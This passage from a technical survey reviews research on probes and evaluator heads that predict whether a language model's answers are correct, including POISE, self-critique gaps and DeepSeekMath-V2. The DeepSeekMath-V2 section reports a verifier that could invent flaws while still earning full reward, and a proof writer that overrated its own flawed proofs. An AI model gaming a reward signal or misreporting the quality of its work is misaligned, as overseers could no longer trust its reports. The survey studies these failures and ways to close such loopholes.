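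On Llama 3.2 3B, the advantage was 21 to 25 points on two public sets of factual questions. When Kazei applied the probe to a different question set, it kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome. Size doesn't explain this, since a Qwen model with 4 billion weights did little better than the smaller one. Kazei points to a difference in training. Llama 3's developers generated refusals for questions that the model would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, while the published reports on the other models describe nothing similar. If that is the cause, learning to answer questions may not give a model a strong correctness signal unless its training also depends on whether its answers are right.

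### Forecasts during the reasoning

A probe has more information to use once the model has begun to reason. Kirin studied Ouro-RLTT, a *looped* model with 2.6 billion weights that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. The probe used hidden states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning on logic puzzles, and only from attempts in which the model had not yet stated an answer. It predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token probabilities.

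Kirin then repeated the test on 1,164 new puzzles and added six facts about each puzzle to the token probabilities, such as the number of rules and the length of the proof. The comparison came out very differently:

| Predictor on the new puzzles | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.530 |
| Token probabilities and facts about the puzzle | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| All of these together | 0.734 |

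Across puzzles, a few facts related to difficulty predicted success about as well as the hidden states did. This doesn't show how much of the probe's signal came from difficulty, because two predictors can be equally accurate for different reasons. Adding the hidden states to those facts raised the AUROC by 0.053, but the 95% interval included zero (−0.006 to 0.109).

Puzzle difficulty can't explain how the probe ranks two attempts at the same puzzle. In 73 such pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect attempt, the probe scored the correct one higher 74% of the time, with an interval of 64% to 83%. But the probe may have picked up how soon the model would answer. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the incorrect attempt reached its answer first 78% of the time. The probe ranked 76% of the pairs correctly when the incorrect attempt finished first, and only 52% of the rest.

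The visible text contained much of the same information. A classifier based on word counts in the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the 73 pairs correctly. Within a question, the probe's results were also close to chance on GSM8K (53%) and uncertain on an earlier version of the model (57%). Even where the signal within a question is real, these results don't prove that hidden states have an advantage over text.

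Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, placed their probes later. Reasoning models often reach an answer, write something like "wait", and try again. Zhang and colleagues recorded the hidden state after each of these intermediate answers and trained a small network to predict whether the answer was right. The AUROC was above 0.9 on competition mathematics for a model with 32 billion weights, and a linear probe was often enough.

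In one 8-billion-parameter model, probes transferred well between two sets of mathematics problems. The same probes scored 0.56 and 0.63 on logic puzzles, but even a probe trained on the puzzles scored only 0.67.

Zhang and colleagues also used the probe to decide when a model should stop reasoning. This saved up to 24% of tokens without reducing accuracy, and they conclude that the models encode whether their answers are correct but fail to use this information. The saving alone does not establish this, because a probe that recognised only easy problems would also save tokens by stopping after the first answer to each of them. Bulut predicts that testing within a problem would substantially reduce the probe's reported accuracy, although the hidden states after a stated answer could contain more information than those from the first few tokens.

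### Finding the step that ruined a solution

An evaluator of plans has to recognise errors in attempts that otherwise look sound. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested this with Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion weights on hard mathematics. They restarted the model from many points in each failed solution and counted how often it went on to succeed. If $\hat p_{t'}$ is the success rate from step $t'$, the best chance still ahead at step $t$ is

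$$V_t^*=\max_{t'\ge t}\hat p_{t'}$$

A solution became unrecoverable at the first step where the best chance of success fell to 10% or less. For some problems, the chance was that low from the start. In other solutions it stayed above 10%, so another attempt could succeed. The rest were recoverable until one step lowered it to 10% or less.

A probe trained to predict whether the final answer was correct reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. When Subhnil and colleagues counted a score of 0.5 or more as "correct", the probe missed 47% of the larger model's recoverable failures and 81% of the failures in which one step had ruined the solution.

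Those are the cases where an evaluator would be most useful, and the overall AUROC doesn't show how badly the probe did on them. The training labels may be part of the problem, as with critics trained only on final results. A second probe, trained on the success rates from the restarts, gave the ruined solutions lower scores than the recoverable ones, reversing the first probe's order. Both probes used hidden states from the same layers, but their designs differed in other ways besides the labels, so the labels may not be the only cause.

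Locating the damaging step was harder. Subhnil and colleagues compared their probes with a rule that uses only the solution's length and picks a step a fixed fraction of the way through. For the smaller model, a probe trained specifically to find the step did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. Averaging five such probes beat it under one of two training settings, so the hidden states probably contained some information about the step.

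Noise in the labels may have kept the probe from finding more information in the hidden states. Each success rate came from only 4 to 16 restarts, and the recorded hidden states sometimes came from an earlier step than intended. Still, Wang and colleagues found a similar result: their critics, trained on a fixed policy, predicted the direction of change in the chance of success barely better than guessing.

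### When the output hides a correct judgement

A model can also compute a good judgement and then give a bad answer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B a list of premises and asked whether a proposed conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half each contained one change that made them invalid. The model answered YES every time, so it scored 50%.

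Villuri and colleagues trained a linear probe on a model's hidden states, and it reached an AUROC of 0.964. They trained the probe on 29 of 30 logical structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every structure, so the probe couldn't rely on having seen the same kind of proof in training.

They then looked at the model's own output scores for the two words. The difference between the scores is

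$$m=u\cdot h_L$$

where $h_L$ is the final hidden state and $u$ is the difference between the output layer's weights for YES and for NO. When the model has to choose between the two words, it answers YES if $m$ is above zero. This difference already ranked the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. It was simply positive in every case. If $m$ were 6 for every valid conclusion and 5 for every invalid one, the model would always answer YES, but a threshold of 5.5 would separate them perfectly.

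Villuri and colleagues fitted one new threshold and raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect, mainly by shifting $m$ towards zero. Most of the knowledge that seemed hidden was therefore available from the model's existing output layer. The probe's remaining advantage was 0.076 in this model and only about 0.01 in models with 4 and 8 billion weights. Anyone planning a new evaluator head should first check how well the model's own yes-or-no scores rank answers.

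Some of the probe's success came from how plausible a conclusion looked, since a probe still reached 0.817 with the premises removed. But when the false conclusion used the same words as the true one in different roles, the score was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so the model had evidently done some of the logical inference.

The probe couldn't do this for every task. In another test, the model had to verify where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid. The probe reached 0.704 for two or three moves but only 0.581 for four to six, since a head can't read off a result that the trunk never computed.

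Villuri and colleagues found no such advantage for hidden states when models wrote their own conclusions. For a model with 4 billion weights under strict grading, a probe on the hidden states reached 0.818, while ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and completeness, reached 0.947. These models often failed by writing fragments, which a reader can spot from the text alone.

### Does the signal belong to the policy?

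Better evidence that a model uses such a signal comes from changing its hidden states. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had the 27-billion-weight Gemma 3 model answer trivia questions, then showed it each answer and asked whether the answer was correct. The model labeled 98% of its correct answers as correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

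Their probe used the hidden state at the line break just after the answer, before the instruction to check it, and predicted the model's later verdict with an AUROC of 0.986. The best combination of stated confidence, token probabilities and whether the answer was right gave 0.908. Because the probe was scored against the model's verdict, it would count as accurate when it predicted that the model would approve a wrong answer.

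The probe was much weaker at predicting which errors the model could fix. Among 856 wrong answers that the model changed, the probe predicted successful corrections with an AUROC of 0.614, compared with 0.475 from the outward signals. On a smaller Qwen model, the figures were 0.774 and 0.568.

Kumaran and colleagues then replaced the inputs for the answer's tokens with averages, which left Gemma almost unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break in a single middle layer recovered about 74% of the lost ability. This shows that later parts of the model can use the information stored there.

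Probes also predicted the verdict at two later positions, but restoring the hidden states there had no effect. Probe accuracy alone would not have distinguished those positions from the line break. Erasing only the line break's state did no harm, apparently because the last token of the answer held much of the same information.

Attempts to improve a policy with a probe's signal have been less successful. Kirin pushed Ouro's hidden states along directions found by probes and gave extra loops to questions that a probe marked as hard. Neither improved the model's answers. These results cover only the methods and small models that Kirin tried, but they are consistent with the possibility that a probe can detect a coming error without identifying anything that would prevent it.

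The evidence that the signal is the policy's own knowledge is strongest once a complete answer is in the context. Gemma's internal judgement affects its statements about its answer, and the logic experiments show a model comparing a conclusion with its premises. For forecasts made before or early in an attempt, most of the measured accuracy could come from the question's difficulty or from clues in the text. The models studied are also far smaller than today's best models, which may do more of their reasoning internally.

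An evaluator head can be useful even if it relies on a signal the policy ignores. In Villuri and colleagues' experiment, a probe gave the correct verdict on 63% of the 82 conclusions that the 4-billion-parameter model misjudged. But the source of the signal affects how long it will remain reliable. If a head predicts failure because the policy tends to answer too soon, and later training teaches the policy to write more before answering, the head may start to approve the same mistakes.

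## Comparing a model's own internal signals with an outside evaluator

A policy's hidden states often predict whether it will succeed, but an evaluator without access to them might predict this just as well. If so, a shared trunk would still save memory, but it wouldn't give the evaluator any knowledge it couldn't get elsewhere. Testing whether sharing improves evaluation therefore requires directly comparing an evaluator that reads the policy's hidden states with an equally trained one that sees only the text.

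### What a fair test requires

Both evaluators need the same labelled examples and the same text. They should also be equally capable, because a strong outside model may judge a weak policy better than the policy judges itself, which would hide any privileged access. Researchers can correct for this by having two models judge each other as well as themselves. Let $A_{ij}$ be the AUROC of an evaluator built from model $i$ when it judges the work of model $j$. The average advantage of judging one's own work is

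$$S=\tfrac12\big[(A_{11}-A_{21})+(A_{22}-A_{12})\big]$$

Suppose model 1 is the better judge overall, scoring 0.80 on both models' work, while model 2 scores 0.70 on both. When judging its own work, model 1 scores 0.10 higher than the outside evaluator, model 2. Model 2 scores 0.10 lower than model 1 when judging its own work, so $S$ is zero.

Privileged access should be easier to find in predictions of what the policy will do than in judgements of a finished answer. What the policy will do depends on its weights, while a knowledgeable outsider can check a finished answer from the text alone.

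### How POISE turns hidden states into a critic

POISE, the method that Choi and colleagues built around their linear probe, uses the policy's internal signals in place of a critic throughout training. Each training step works as follows:

1. The policy writes two independent responses to each prompt, and a checker gives each response a reward of 1 or 0.
2. The program collects the probe's inputs: hidden states from layer 19, averaged over the last ten tokens of the prompt and of the reasoning, and three statistics on token entropy (the policy's uncertainty about each next token). For Qwen3-4B, this makes 5,123 numbers per response.
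3. The probe turns these numbers into a predicted success rate. The prediction from the first response becomes the baseline for the second, and the prediction from the second becomes the baseline for the first.
4. The policy trains on the difference between each reward and its baseline, using PPO's clipped objective.
5. The program refits the probe on these responses and a store of recent ones. The target for each response is the reward of the other response to the same prompt.

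The probe costs almost nothing to run because the policy update already computes the hidden states.

The swap in step 3 keeps the policy's gradient unbiased. With reward $R$ and baseline $b$, the gradient estimate for a prompt $x$ averages to

$$\mathbb E_y\big[R\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]-\mathbb E_y\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the gradient we want. If $b$ doesn't depend on the response $y$, the second term equals $b\,\nabla\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)$, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. The baseline then reduces noise without changing the average update. If $b$ does depend on $y$, the second term generally isn't zero.

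Suppose the probe reads each solution before setting the baseline for it. The policy writes two correct solutions, one confident and one hesitant, and the probe predicts a reward of 0.8 for the first and 0.4 for the second. Both earn a reward of 1, so their advantages are 0.2 and 0.6, and training favours hesitation. A probe that could tell perfectly whether each response was right would be even worse, because every advantage would be zero and the policy would stop learning.

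Choi and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with different baselines. The table gives average accuracy on seven competition benchmarks.

| Source of the baseline | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 25.8% |
| Probe reading the same response | 40.7% |
| Probe reading the other response, entropy only | 46.3% |
| Probe reading the other response, reasoning states only | 48.7% |
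| Separate critic as large as the policy | 49.3% |
| Probe reading the other response, all inputs | 50.1% |

Performance fell by 9.4 points when the evaluator read the same response. A supervisor of plans needs an evaluator's knowledge of a particular attempt, but that knowledge is harmful in a baseline.

POISE also allows more variety in each batch. For a fixed budget of $B$ responses with $m$ responses per prompt, Choi and colleagues show that the covariance of the gradient estimate is

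$$\frac{1}{B}\Sigma_w+\frac{m}{B}\Sigma_b$$

where $\Sigma_w$ comes from differences between responses to the same prompt and $\Sigma_b$ from differences between prompts. DAPO, the method they mainly compare against, uses the average reward of a group of eight responses as the baseline. A batch of 1,024 responses then covers 128 prompts, while POISE covers 512 and cuts the second term to a quarter. DAPO also discards any group in which every response earned the same reward, since all its advantages are zero, and has to generate more responses to replace it.

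In the mathematics results that Choi and colleagues released in May 2026, POISE averaged 50.0% on Qwen3-4B and DAPO averaged 50.8%. On a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, POISE averaged 30.3% and DAPO averaged 29.6%. POISE took about a quarter less time than DAPO on both models, for example 36 hours instead of 49 on Qwen3-4B.

A later experiment on following instructions includes RLOO as a control. RLOO also draws two responses per prompt, but it uses the other response's actual reward as the baseline. Qwen3-4B averaged 58.7% before training, 58.4% after RLOO, 60.8% after DAPO and 62.3% after POISE. The probe's prediction was evidently a better baseline than a single actual reward.

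### POISE and a separate critic

POISE's lead of 0.8 points over PPO with a critic as large as the policy is the same size as DAPO's lead over POISE in May. Choi and colleagues describe that earlier result as comparable performance, so this one should also be called comparable. In a wider test covering code, logic, science and other subjects, POISE averaged 58.1% on Qwen3-4B and PPO with a full-size critic averaged 57.2%. Much of this difference comes from logic, where POISE scored 22.3% and PPO 13.5%. PPO did better on code, mathematics and predicting what programs will output. On OLMo-3-7B, POISE averaged 49.9% and PPO 49.3%.

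So a linear probe can replace a network of several billion weights with little or no loss in the policy's performance. That is a strong result for training. But the video-game experiments showed that a policy's score is a poor measure of its evaluator's accuracy, so the direct comparison of predictions matters more here.

Choi and colleagues trained both evaluators on the same 4,096 examples. They then sampled eight responses to each prompt in a new set and compared the evaluators' predictions with the observed success rates. The table gives the correlations for two of the four policies, Qwen3-4B and OpenAI's 120-billion-weight GPT-OSS.

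| Task | Critic, Qwen3-4B | Probe, Qwen3-4B | Critic, GPT-OSS | Probe, GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (DAPO-Math) | 0.676 | 0.870 | 0.495 | 0.661 |
| Mathematics (DeepScaleR) | 0.384 | 0.609 | 0.531 | 0.806 |
| Coding | 0.056 | 0.612 | 0.602 | 0.623 |
| Tool use | 0.440 | 0.840 | 0.752 | 0.836 |
| Following instructions | 0.150 | 0.642 | 0.341 | 0.671 |

Across all four policies and five datasets, the probe had the higher correlation in 18 of 20 cases and the smaller average error in 16.

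These figures are weaker evidence for privileged access than they appear, because the two evaluators had different inputs. The critic received only the prompt, while the probe also had information from a complete response to it. One response reveals a lot about how hard a prompt is. Suppose the policy solves half of the prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A predictor based only on whether a single attempt succeeded would have a correlation of 0.8 with the true success rates.

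When Choi and colleagues limited the probe to hidden states from the prompt, its correlation on mathematics fell to 0.569, below the critic's 0.676. Its average error was still slightly smaller (0.234 against 0.262). The full probe scored 0.838 in that experiment, not 0.870, so the two sets of figures may not be exactly comparable. Still, most of the probe's advantage seems to come from using hidden states from an attempt.

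Mean token entropy alone reached 0.780. Combined with the entropy statistics, hidden states from the first layer gave 0.807 and those from layer 19 gave 0.834. A first-layer state has undergone very little computation and probably reflects mainly which tokens are nearby, so only a small part of the accuracy must depend on what the deeper layers computed. Entropy comes from the policy, not the text, but a developer could give it to an outside evaluator as a few extra numbers.

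The critic started from the same pretrained weights as the policy, so it wasn't entirely an outside evaluator. Its 4,096 training examples may also be too few to train billions of weights. On coding, the critic for Qwen3-4B had an average error of 0.499, while guessing 50% for every prompt would give an average error of at most 0.5.

The probe's training target also differs from what a supervisor would want to know. The target is the reward of the other response, so the probe learns to predict how often the policy solves the prompt. A fatal mistake in the response it reads is useful only as a sign that the prompt is hard, so the probe isn't trained to choose between two plans for the same task. Choi and colleagues say that the probe isn't verifying the reasoning it reads.

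### The probe's accuracy during training

POISE provides some of the best evidence on whether a readout stays accurate as the policy changes. During the first 100 steps of one run, Qwen3-4B's average reward rose from about 0.45 to 0.65. The probe's average error stayed between 0.28 and 0.33 throughout the run, rising slightly. On OLMo-3-7B, the reward rose from about 0.28 to 0.60, and the error settled at 0.34 to 0.36.

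These errors are much larger than the 0.141 in the direct comparison on mathematics, but the targets are noisier because training draws only two responses per prompt. If the policy solves a prompt 70% of the time, a perfect prediction of 0.7 differs from a single result by 0.42 on average. The program also refits the probe at every step, so we can't tell from these figures how long an old probe would have remained accurate.

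In the May experiments, Choi and colleagues compared the probe with a separate critic every ten steps, using eight new responses per prompt to measure the true success rate. The critic, which was trained on all the rollouts collected so far, was slightly more accurate than the probe. More data may have let it catch up, which would fit the theoretical argument that sharing features mainly reduces the number of examples needed. But the test used prompts from the training run, so the critic may have memorized the policy's earlier results on some of them.

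In their ICML 2026 work on HISTA and NumCa, Chen and colleagues also estimate value from hidden states.

### Models judging each other's answers

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) had models judge both themselves and each other, giving the judges the same text. They collected each model's answers to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, and had another model grade them against the correct answers. They then fine-tuned each judge on about 10,000 graded examples from the model it would judge, and tested it on about 3,500 new questions. One version of the judge predicted from the question alone whether the model would get it right. The other also saw the model's full answer.

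| Model being judged | Judge | AUROC, question only | AUROC, question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |

Qwen was the better judge of both models, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to its greater knowledge of the subjects. It answered 83.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 78.3% for Llama. After the formula for $S$ removes this difference in skill, a model's advantage in judging its own work is +0.013 when the judge sees only the question and −0.017 when it also sees the answer. For a smaller pair, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, the values are +0.009 and −0.014.

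Differences this small are probably noise, although both pairs show the same pattern. A slight advantage in forecasting would fit the six-point gap that Kadavath and colleagues found between models of the same design. A slight disadvantage in checking answers also makes sense, because a model that answered wrongly for lack of a fact still lacks that fact when checking, while an outside judge may know it.

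The experiment tests fine-tuned copies of a model, not heads that read its original hidden states. A copy that rereads the model's answer repeats much of the original computation, but the new prompt and the fine-tuning change the hidden states somewhat. A head on the original states could therefore have an advantage that this test missed. That advantage would have to come from information the copy could neither preserve nor recompute, and such information seems unlikely to amount to much for answers averaging about 200 tokens.

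Xiao and colleagues also trained one judge, based on Qwen3-8B, on the records of eight models. It predicted Qwen3-8B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a Qwen3-8B judge trained only on its own record. The general judge had about eight times as many examples, so this isn't a fair test of privileged access. But the result suggests that training on other models' answers, which are easy to collect, is a practical alternative to privileged access.

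The general judge also reached 0.876 on Phi-3-mini, a model absent from its training data, compared with 0.853 for a judge trained on Phi-3-mini's own record. In a version given only the question and the chosen option, removing the name of the answering model lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. On these questions, being able to tell whether an answer is right evidently matters far more than knowing which model gave it.

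This skill transferred less well to new kinds of question. On a set of trivia questions, the general judge ranked answers as well as a judge trained on trivia, but its probabilities were off by an average of 10.5 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the trivia-trained judge. Adjusting the general judge's probabilities using 5% of the trivia data reduced its average error to 3.1 points.

An outside model's hidden states can also be more informative than the policy's own. Villuri and colleagues' probe on Qwen3-0.6B reached an AUROC of 0.964 on logic problems, while a probe on the larger Phi-3.5-mini reached 0.990 on the same problems.

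### Models predicting their own behaviour

Correctness may be the wrong place to look for privileged access, because an outsider can check it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, instead studied a fact about the model itself, namely which of two sentences it considers more probable. Take "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". The direct measure of a model's preference is

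$$\Delta_{\text{direct}}=\log P(S_1)-\log P(S_2)$$

The prompted measure compares the probabilities of the model's two possible replies when it is asked which of two sentences is better English. If a model has privileged access to its own preferences, its replies should match its own direct preferences more closely than they match another model's.

Comparing how well a model predicts itself with how well other models predict it would be misleading, because a model resembles itself more than it resembles most others. Song and colleagues therefore tested 21 models of varying similarity, including copies of one model that differed only in their random starting weights. For each pair, they measured how well one model's replies correlated with the other's direct preferences. They then checked whether a model predicted itself better than its similarity to other models would explain.

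A model's replies matched the direct preferences of near-identical models about as well as its own. The replies and direct preferences both usually favored the grammatical sentence, but they agreed only weakly after correcting for chance (about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement). Song and colleagues also found no sign of privileged access in a second experiment, on predicting the next word.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, reached the opposite conclusion with models trained for the task. They asked a model how it would respond to a hypothetical prompt, such as whether it would output an even number or choose the more wealth-seeking option, and it had to answer without writing out any reasoning. They fine-tuned this model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then fine-tuned a second model on the same number and kind of examples of the first model's behaviour.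 Both had to predict the first model's responses to new sets of prompts.

Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o was generally more capable. Binder and colleagues ruled out a shortage of training examples as the explanation. Song and colleagues object that the two models differ in many ways, so Llama's knowledge may be better suited to predicting its own behaviour even if it has no access to its internal states.

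A second experiment partly answers this. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to behave differently, without training it to predict the new behaviour. Its predictions about itself still shifted to match the new behaviour. Fixed knowledge of its old behaviour can't explain this shift, although the fine-tuning might have changed the predictions and the behaviour in parallel.

Models predicted their own responses poorly when the prediction depended on a long output, such as a story, and the training did not carry over to other tasks that involve self-knowledge. A language-model agent's plan is also a long output, and its success depends on many later steps. If a model predicts its own response by partly computing it in advance, as Binder and colleagues suggest, it would have to fit much of that work into the layers available before its first word.

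### Differences that could reconcile the results

Training probably explains much of the disagreement between Song and colleagues and Binder and colleagues. Song and colleagues tested models without fine-tuning them. Binder and colleagues found that, before fine-tuning, models predicted their own responses no better than a baseline that always guesses the most common response. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o's average accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. Evaluator heads also get such training, so the negative result on grammar is weak evidence against them. Song and colleagues' stricter control for similarity between models may also explain some of the disagreement. Applying that control to fine-tuned models would help settle this.

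The advantage of self-prediction also seems to depend on what is being predicted. It was largest for quirks of behaviour, almost absent for success on a question, and absent for the correctness of a visible answer. We would expect this order if self-prediction helps more when the outcome is more a fact about the policy than about the world. A head that forecasts which tasks a policy will fail could therefore benefit a little from the policy's own features. A head that checks a finished plan may do better with features from a stronger model.

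POISE's advantage over its critic could arise without privileged access. The probe's input included an attempt that the critic wasn't given, and the probe had about 5,000 weights to fit, while the critic had billions. With only 4,096 examples, either difference could produce a large gap.

Two changes to the experiment would distinguish between these explanations. First, researchers could have a second model read the same prompts and responses, fit the same linear probe to its hidden states, and then repeat the test with the two models' roles reversed to calculate $S$. Second, they could train the probes on whether each response was right and score them only on pairs of responses to the same prompt. If the second model's hidden states worked as well as the policy's in both tests, the policy's features would be a way to read the text with little extra compute, but would contain no special knowledge.

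## Studies of models asked to judge their own work

When a language model writes an answer and is then prompted to judge whether the answer is right, the policy and the evaluator share every weight. If the model still misjudges the answer, the cause may be the prompt, the training or a gap in its knowledge.

### The generator-discriminator-critique gap

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, compared three things a model can do with the same question: *generate* an answer, *discriminate* (give a probability that an answer has flaws), and *critique* (describe a flaw in words). Their main task was to summarize one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. They trained each model on all the tasks together, so that any information about a mistake available to it when answering should also be available when critiquing.

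To compare these abilities on one scale, they measured how much each one improves the model's answers:

1. The model writes two answers to the same question. The quality of an average answer measures generation.
2. The model gives each answer a probability of being flawed. The quality of the answer with the lower probability measures discrimination.
3. The model writes a critique of each answer, and a person rates how serious each valid criticism is. The quality of the answer with the milder criticism measures critique.

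Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and a discriminator picks the better of two answers to each question. If the errors are independent, both answers are wrong 16% of the time, so a perfect discriminator would raise accuracy to 84%. If the model's own discrimination raises accuracy to 78% and its critiques raise it to 70%, the generator-discriminator gap is 18 points and the generator-critique gap is 10. The remaining 8 points are the critique-discriminator gap, which measures how much better the model detects flaws than states them.

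Because both answers are to the same question, a discriminator can't score well just by recognising hard questions, as some probes may have done.

Saunders and colleagues tested five models on the summaries and on four tasks that a program could check. Discrimination and critique both did better than plain generation, except where a model couldn't do the task at all. Discrimination did better than critique on summaries and on 3-SAT, a logic task in which the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. Critique did better on addition and reading comprehension. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though the flaws in those summaries were harder to criticise. But as the models improved, the critique-discriminator gap on summaries stayed about the same.

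Saunders and colleagues conclude that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't put into critiques. The summary results are weak evidence of this because, as the researchers point out, a discriminator might recognise a writer's style and guess that this writer makes more mistakes. The 3-SAT result is harder to explain this way. In that task, a critique has to name a condition that the answer breaks, and the models were better at detecting that something was wrong than at finding the broken condition. The measurement may partly explain why critique did better on two tasks, since a person or program checks each critique and a model can therefore offer criticisms it has little confidence in.

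The critiques still helped people. Some labelers wrote summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw, which other labelers found 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the model's critiques. For summaries written by the model, critiques raised the share in which labelers found any flaw from 54% to 78%.

### A proof writer that overrated its own proofs

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to write mathematical proofs. When they asked it for a proof and an evaluation in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even if a separate verifier easily found flaws. It could, however, improve a proof when given the verifier's criticism.

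The verifier was trained on proofs that mathematicians had scored as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). It learned to list a proof's problems and predict its score. Its reward was $1-|s'-s|$, where $s'$ is the predicted score and $s$ is the mathematicians' score. Because this reward depended only on the scores, a verifier could invent a problem in a flawed proof and still earn full reward if it predicted the right score.

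To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues trained a *meta-verifier* on experts' ratings of the verifier's analyses. It checks whether the problems listed in an analysis exist and justify the score. They then trained the verifier further, multiplying its reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its score predictions stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier's ratings were used both in the reward and to measure the improvement, so the verifier may partly have learned to write what the meta-verifier rates highly rather than better analyses.

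They then trained the proof writer to evaluate itself. It writes a proof and an analysis that ends in a score $s'$. The verifier gives the proof a score $s$, and meta-verification gives the analysis a rating $m$. If the response has the required format, the reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m$$

The model gets some reward for admitting an error, but much more for fixing it. A worthless proof scores 0 if the model calls it perfect and 0.24 if the model gives an accurate, well-justified analysis of it. A rigorous proof scores 0.76 even if the model calls it worthless, and 1 if the model evaluates it accurately.

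Shao and colleagues trained in rounds to produce a proof writer that can also verify proofs. In each round, they trained the verifier first and started the proof writer from the verifier's weights. Between rounds, they combined the two skills by fine-tuning a single model on selected outputs, and they started the next verifier from that model. If the overconfident proof writer had also started from a verifier, its weights probably still held some skill at finding flaws, but it didn't use that skill when asked to evaluate a proof it had just written.

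As the proof writer improved, its errors became harder for the verifier to find. To label new proofs and keep the verifier up to date, Shao and colleagues had it analyse each proof many times. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score passed meta-verification, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a genuine problem, the proof received a 1. In the last two rounds this process replaced human labelling entirely, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with experts' judgements. This is one way to keep an evaluator from falling behind its policy, but it takes a lot of compute because every label needs many passes through a large model.

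The final model's self-evaluations were informative. Shao and colleagues had it make 32 independent attempts at each of 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, with up to seven revisions per attempt. The proof it rated highest was much better than the average one, according to DeepSeek's own verifier. That verifier came from the same series of models, so it may miss the same errors. The experiment resembles the discrimination test of Saunders and colleagues, but with 32 candidates instead of two.

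Human experts graded the competition results. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. It started with 64 proofs per problem, wrote 64 analyses of each proof and revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. Its proofs of the problems it fully solved passed all 64 checks, and it usually found real flaws in its proofs of the others. A model can therefore learn to judge its own difficult proofs well. Finding out whether combining the two skills made it a better judge would require a comparison with a verifier trained separately throughout.

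### Whether training one skill improves the other

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, researchers trained one copy of each model only to solve mathematics problems and another only to judge its own solutions. Each copy trained for 1,000 steps, with rewards based on the same reference answers. The judging examples contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model couldn't do well by always giving the same verdict.

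The table shows the average share of problems solved on six benchmarks, the average solution length, and how often the models correctly judged solutions written by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Model | Trained to | Problems solved | Tokens per solution | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Solve | 20.2% | 1,604 | 46.0% | 45.6% |
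| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Judge | 21.7% | 1,227 | 62.3% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Solve | 28.5% | 3,273 | 55.2% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Judge | 29.5% | 1,936 | 65.7% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Solve | 38.9% | 4,458 | 68.8% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Judge | 38.4% | 1,152 | 69.5% | 64.5% |

The researchers conclude that learning to judge improves solving, but learning to solve doesn't improve judging. Results from the two smaller models support this. Learning to solve barely changed the smallest model's verdicts and didn't improve how well it judged its own solutions during training, and it made the 3-billion-parameter model's verdicts worse. But it improved the largest model's verdicts by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points from learning to judge, so the asymmetry may be limited to small models.

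Learning to judge produced about as many correct solutions as learning to solve, with far fewer tokens. One reason may be that checking an answer often involves solving the problem again. In the paper's notation, the judge receives the question and the final answer but not the reasoning, and it can write up to 10,240 tokens before its verdict. If the judge does solve the problem again, practice at judging includes practice at solving, while a model can practise solving without ever giving a verdict. This overlap would make transfer go mainly from judging to solving, whatever features the model uses for the two tasks.

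Another experiment suggests that the judge-trained models also learned to detect errors. The researchers had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems, then asked models to continue the solutions. The judge-trained model recovered from the mistakes much more often than the solve-trained one, which did little better than the untrained model.

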